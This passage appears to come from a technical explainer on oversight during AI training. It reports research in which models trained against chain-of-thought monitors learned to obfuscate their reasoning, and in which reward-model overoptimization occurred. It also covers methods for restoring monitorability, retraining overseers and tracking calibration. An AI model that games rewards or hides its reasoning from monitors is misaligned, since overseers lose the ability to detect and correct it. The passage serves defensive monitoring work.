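These results all come from one dataset and models with at most 8 billion parameters. The detector also read the original model's states, which ruled out representation drift. Cundy and Gleave recommend recall above 90%, strong regularization and a separate monitor that is not used in training.

### Keeping monitors reliable

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, published by OpenAI in March 2025) found that training against a monitor of a model's written reasoning helped at first but made the monitor unreliable as training continued.

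Researchers have since tried to prevent or repair this damage. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) adds a training stage that makes a model's reasoning more informative about the output that follows. Without using any labels for misconduct, this stage restored most or all of the lost monitorability in three models with degraded reasoning. In undamaged models, it also helped probes predict unsafe behaviour.

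*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes training twice. After the first run, a language model compares outputs with high and low rewards and describes what the reward favours. The second run includes this description in the prompt so that the policy learns to discuss the reward openly in its reasoning.

Developers can also update the overseer. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), a predictor scores a policy's proposals during training. Between training segments, the researchers carry out some of the highest-rated proposals and add the real results to the predictor's records. This targets the errors that training is most likely to reward, but it can't reveal good proposals that the predictor rates too low. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that periodically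 retraining the reward model produced better policies. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), repeated retraining reduced overoptimization, but the gains began to level off after three rounds.

### What to track

Developers can look for these problems by recording a few measurements at regular intervals during training.

| Measurement | Possible warning | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
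| Share of outputs in the middle band | A steady rise or a sudden fall | Bad outputs that score below the band |
| Error on a random labelled sample | More bad outputs than the scores predict | Rare errors and wrong labels |
| Agreement with an overseer not used in training | A decline | Mistakes that both overseers make |
| Date and training step of each recalibration | A long gap or a large change in the policy | Drift since the last check |

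The share of outputs in the band is the easiest to measure because it needs no labels. But it is hard to interpret alone, since a drop could mean that the policy has improved or that its bad outputs now get low scores.

A random labelled sample can distinguish between these explanations. Landesberg and Narayan label a small sample from each new policy and test whether the average difference between the labels and the calibrated scores is zero. If it isn't, the developer recalibrates the judge or stops relying on its absolute scores. In their experiment, a judge calibrated on one policy passed this test on three others but overrated a deliberately unhelpful policy by 0.31.

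An average over all outputs can hide errors that cancel out, so the developer should check each band separately. In the middle band of the invented example, where 40% of outputs are bad, 100 labels give a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Random audits can supply these labels. The low band needs a larger sample because only 1.8% of its outputs are bad. A sample of 100 would contain about two bad outputs on average, too few to detect a doubling of the rate. With 1,000 labels, the margin of error is about 0.8 percentage points.

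The overseer kept out of training should differ from the one that supplies the rewards, or they may share blind spots. The held-out overseer also becomes less independent if a developer repeatedly uses it to choose between versions of the policy. Prinster and colleagues describe the general form of this bias, in which selecting the policy that looks safest favours policies whose estimated risk is too low.

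*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends storing thresholds, prompts and normalization rules with each version of the reward model, since all of them affect the reward. Without this record, a developer could mistake a jump in reward caused by a new threshold for an improvement in the policy. Recalibrating only between training segments makes it easier to tell a threshold change from a real improvement.
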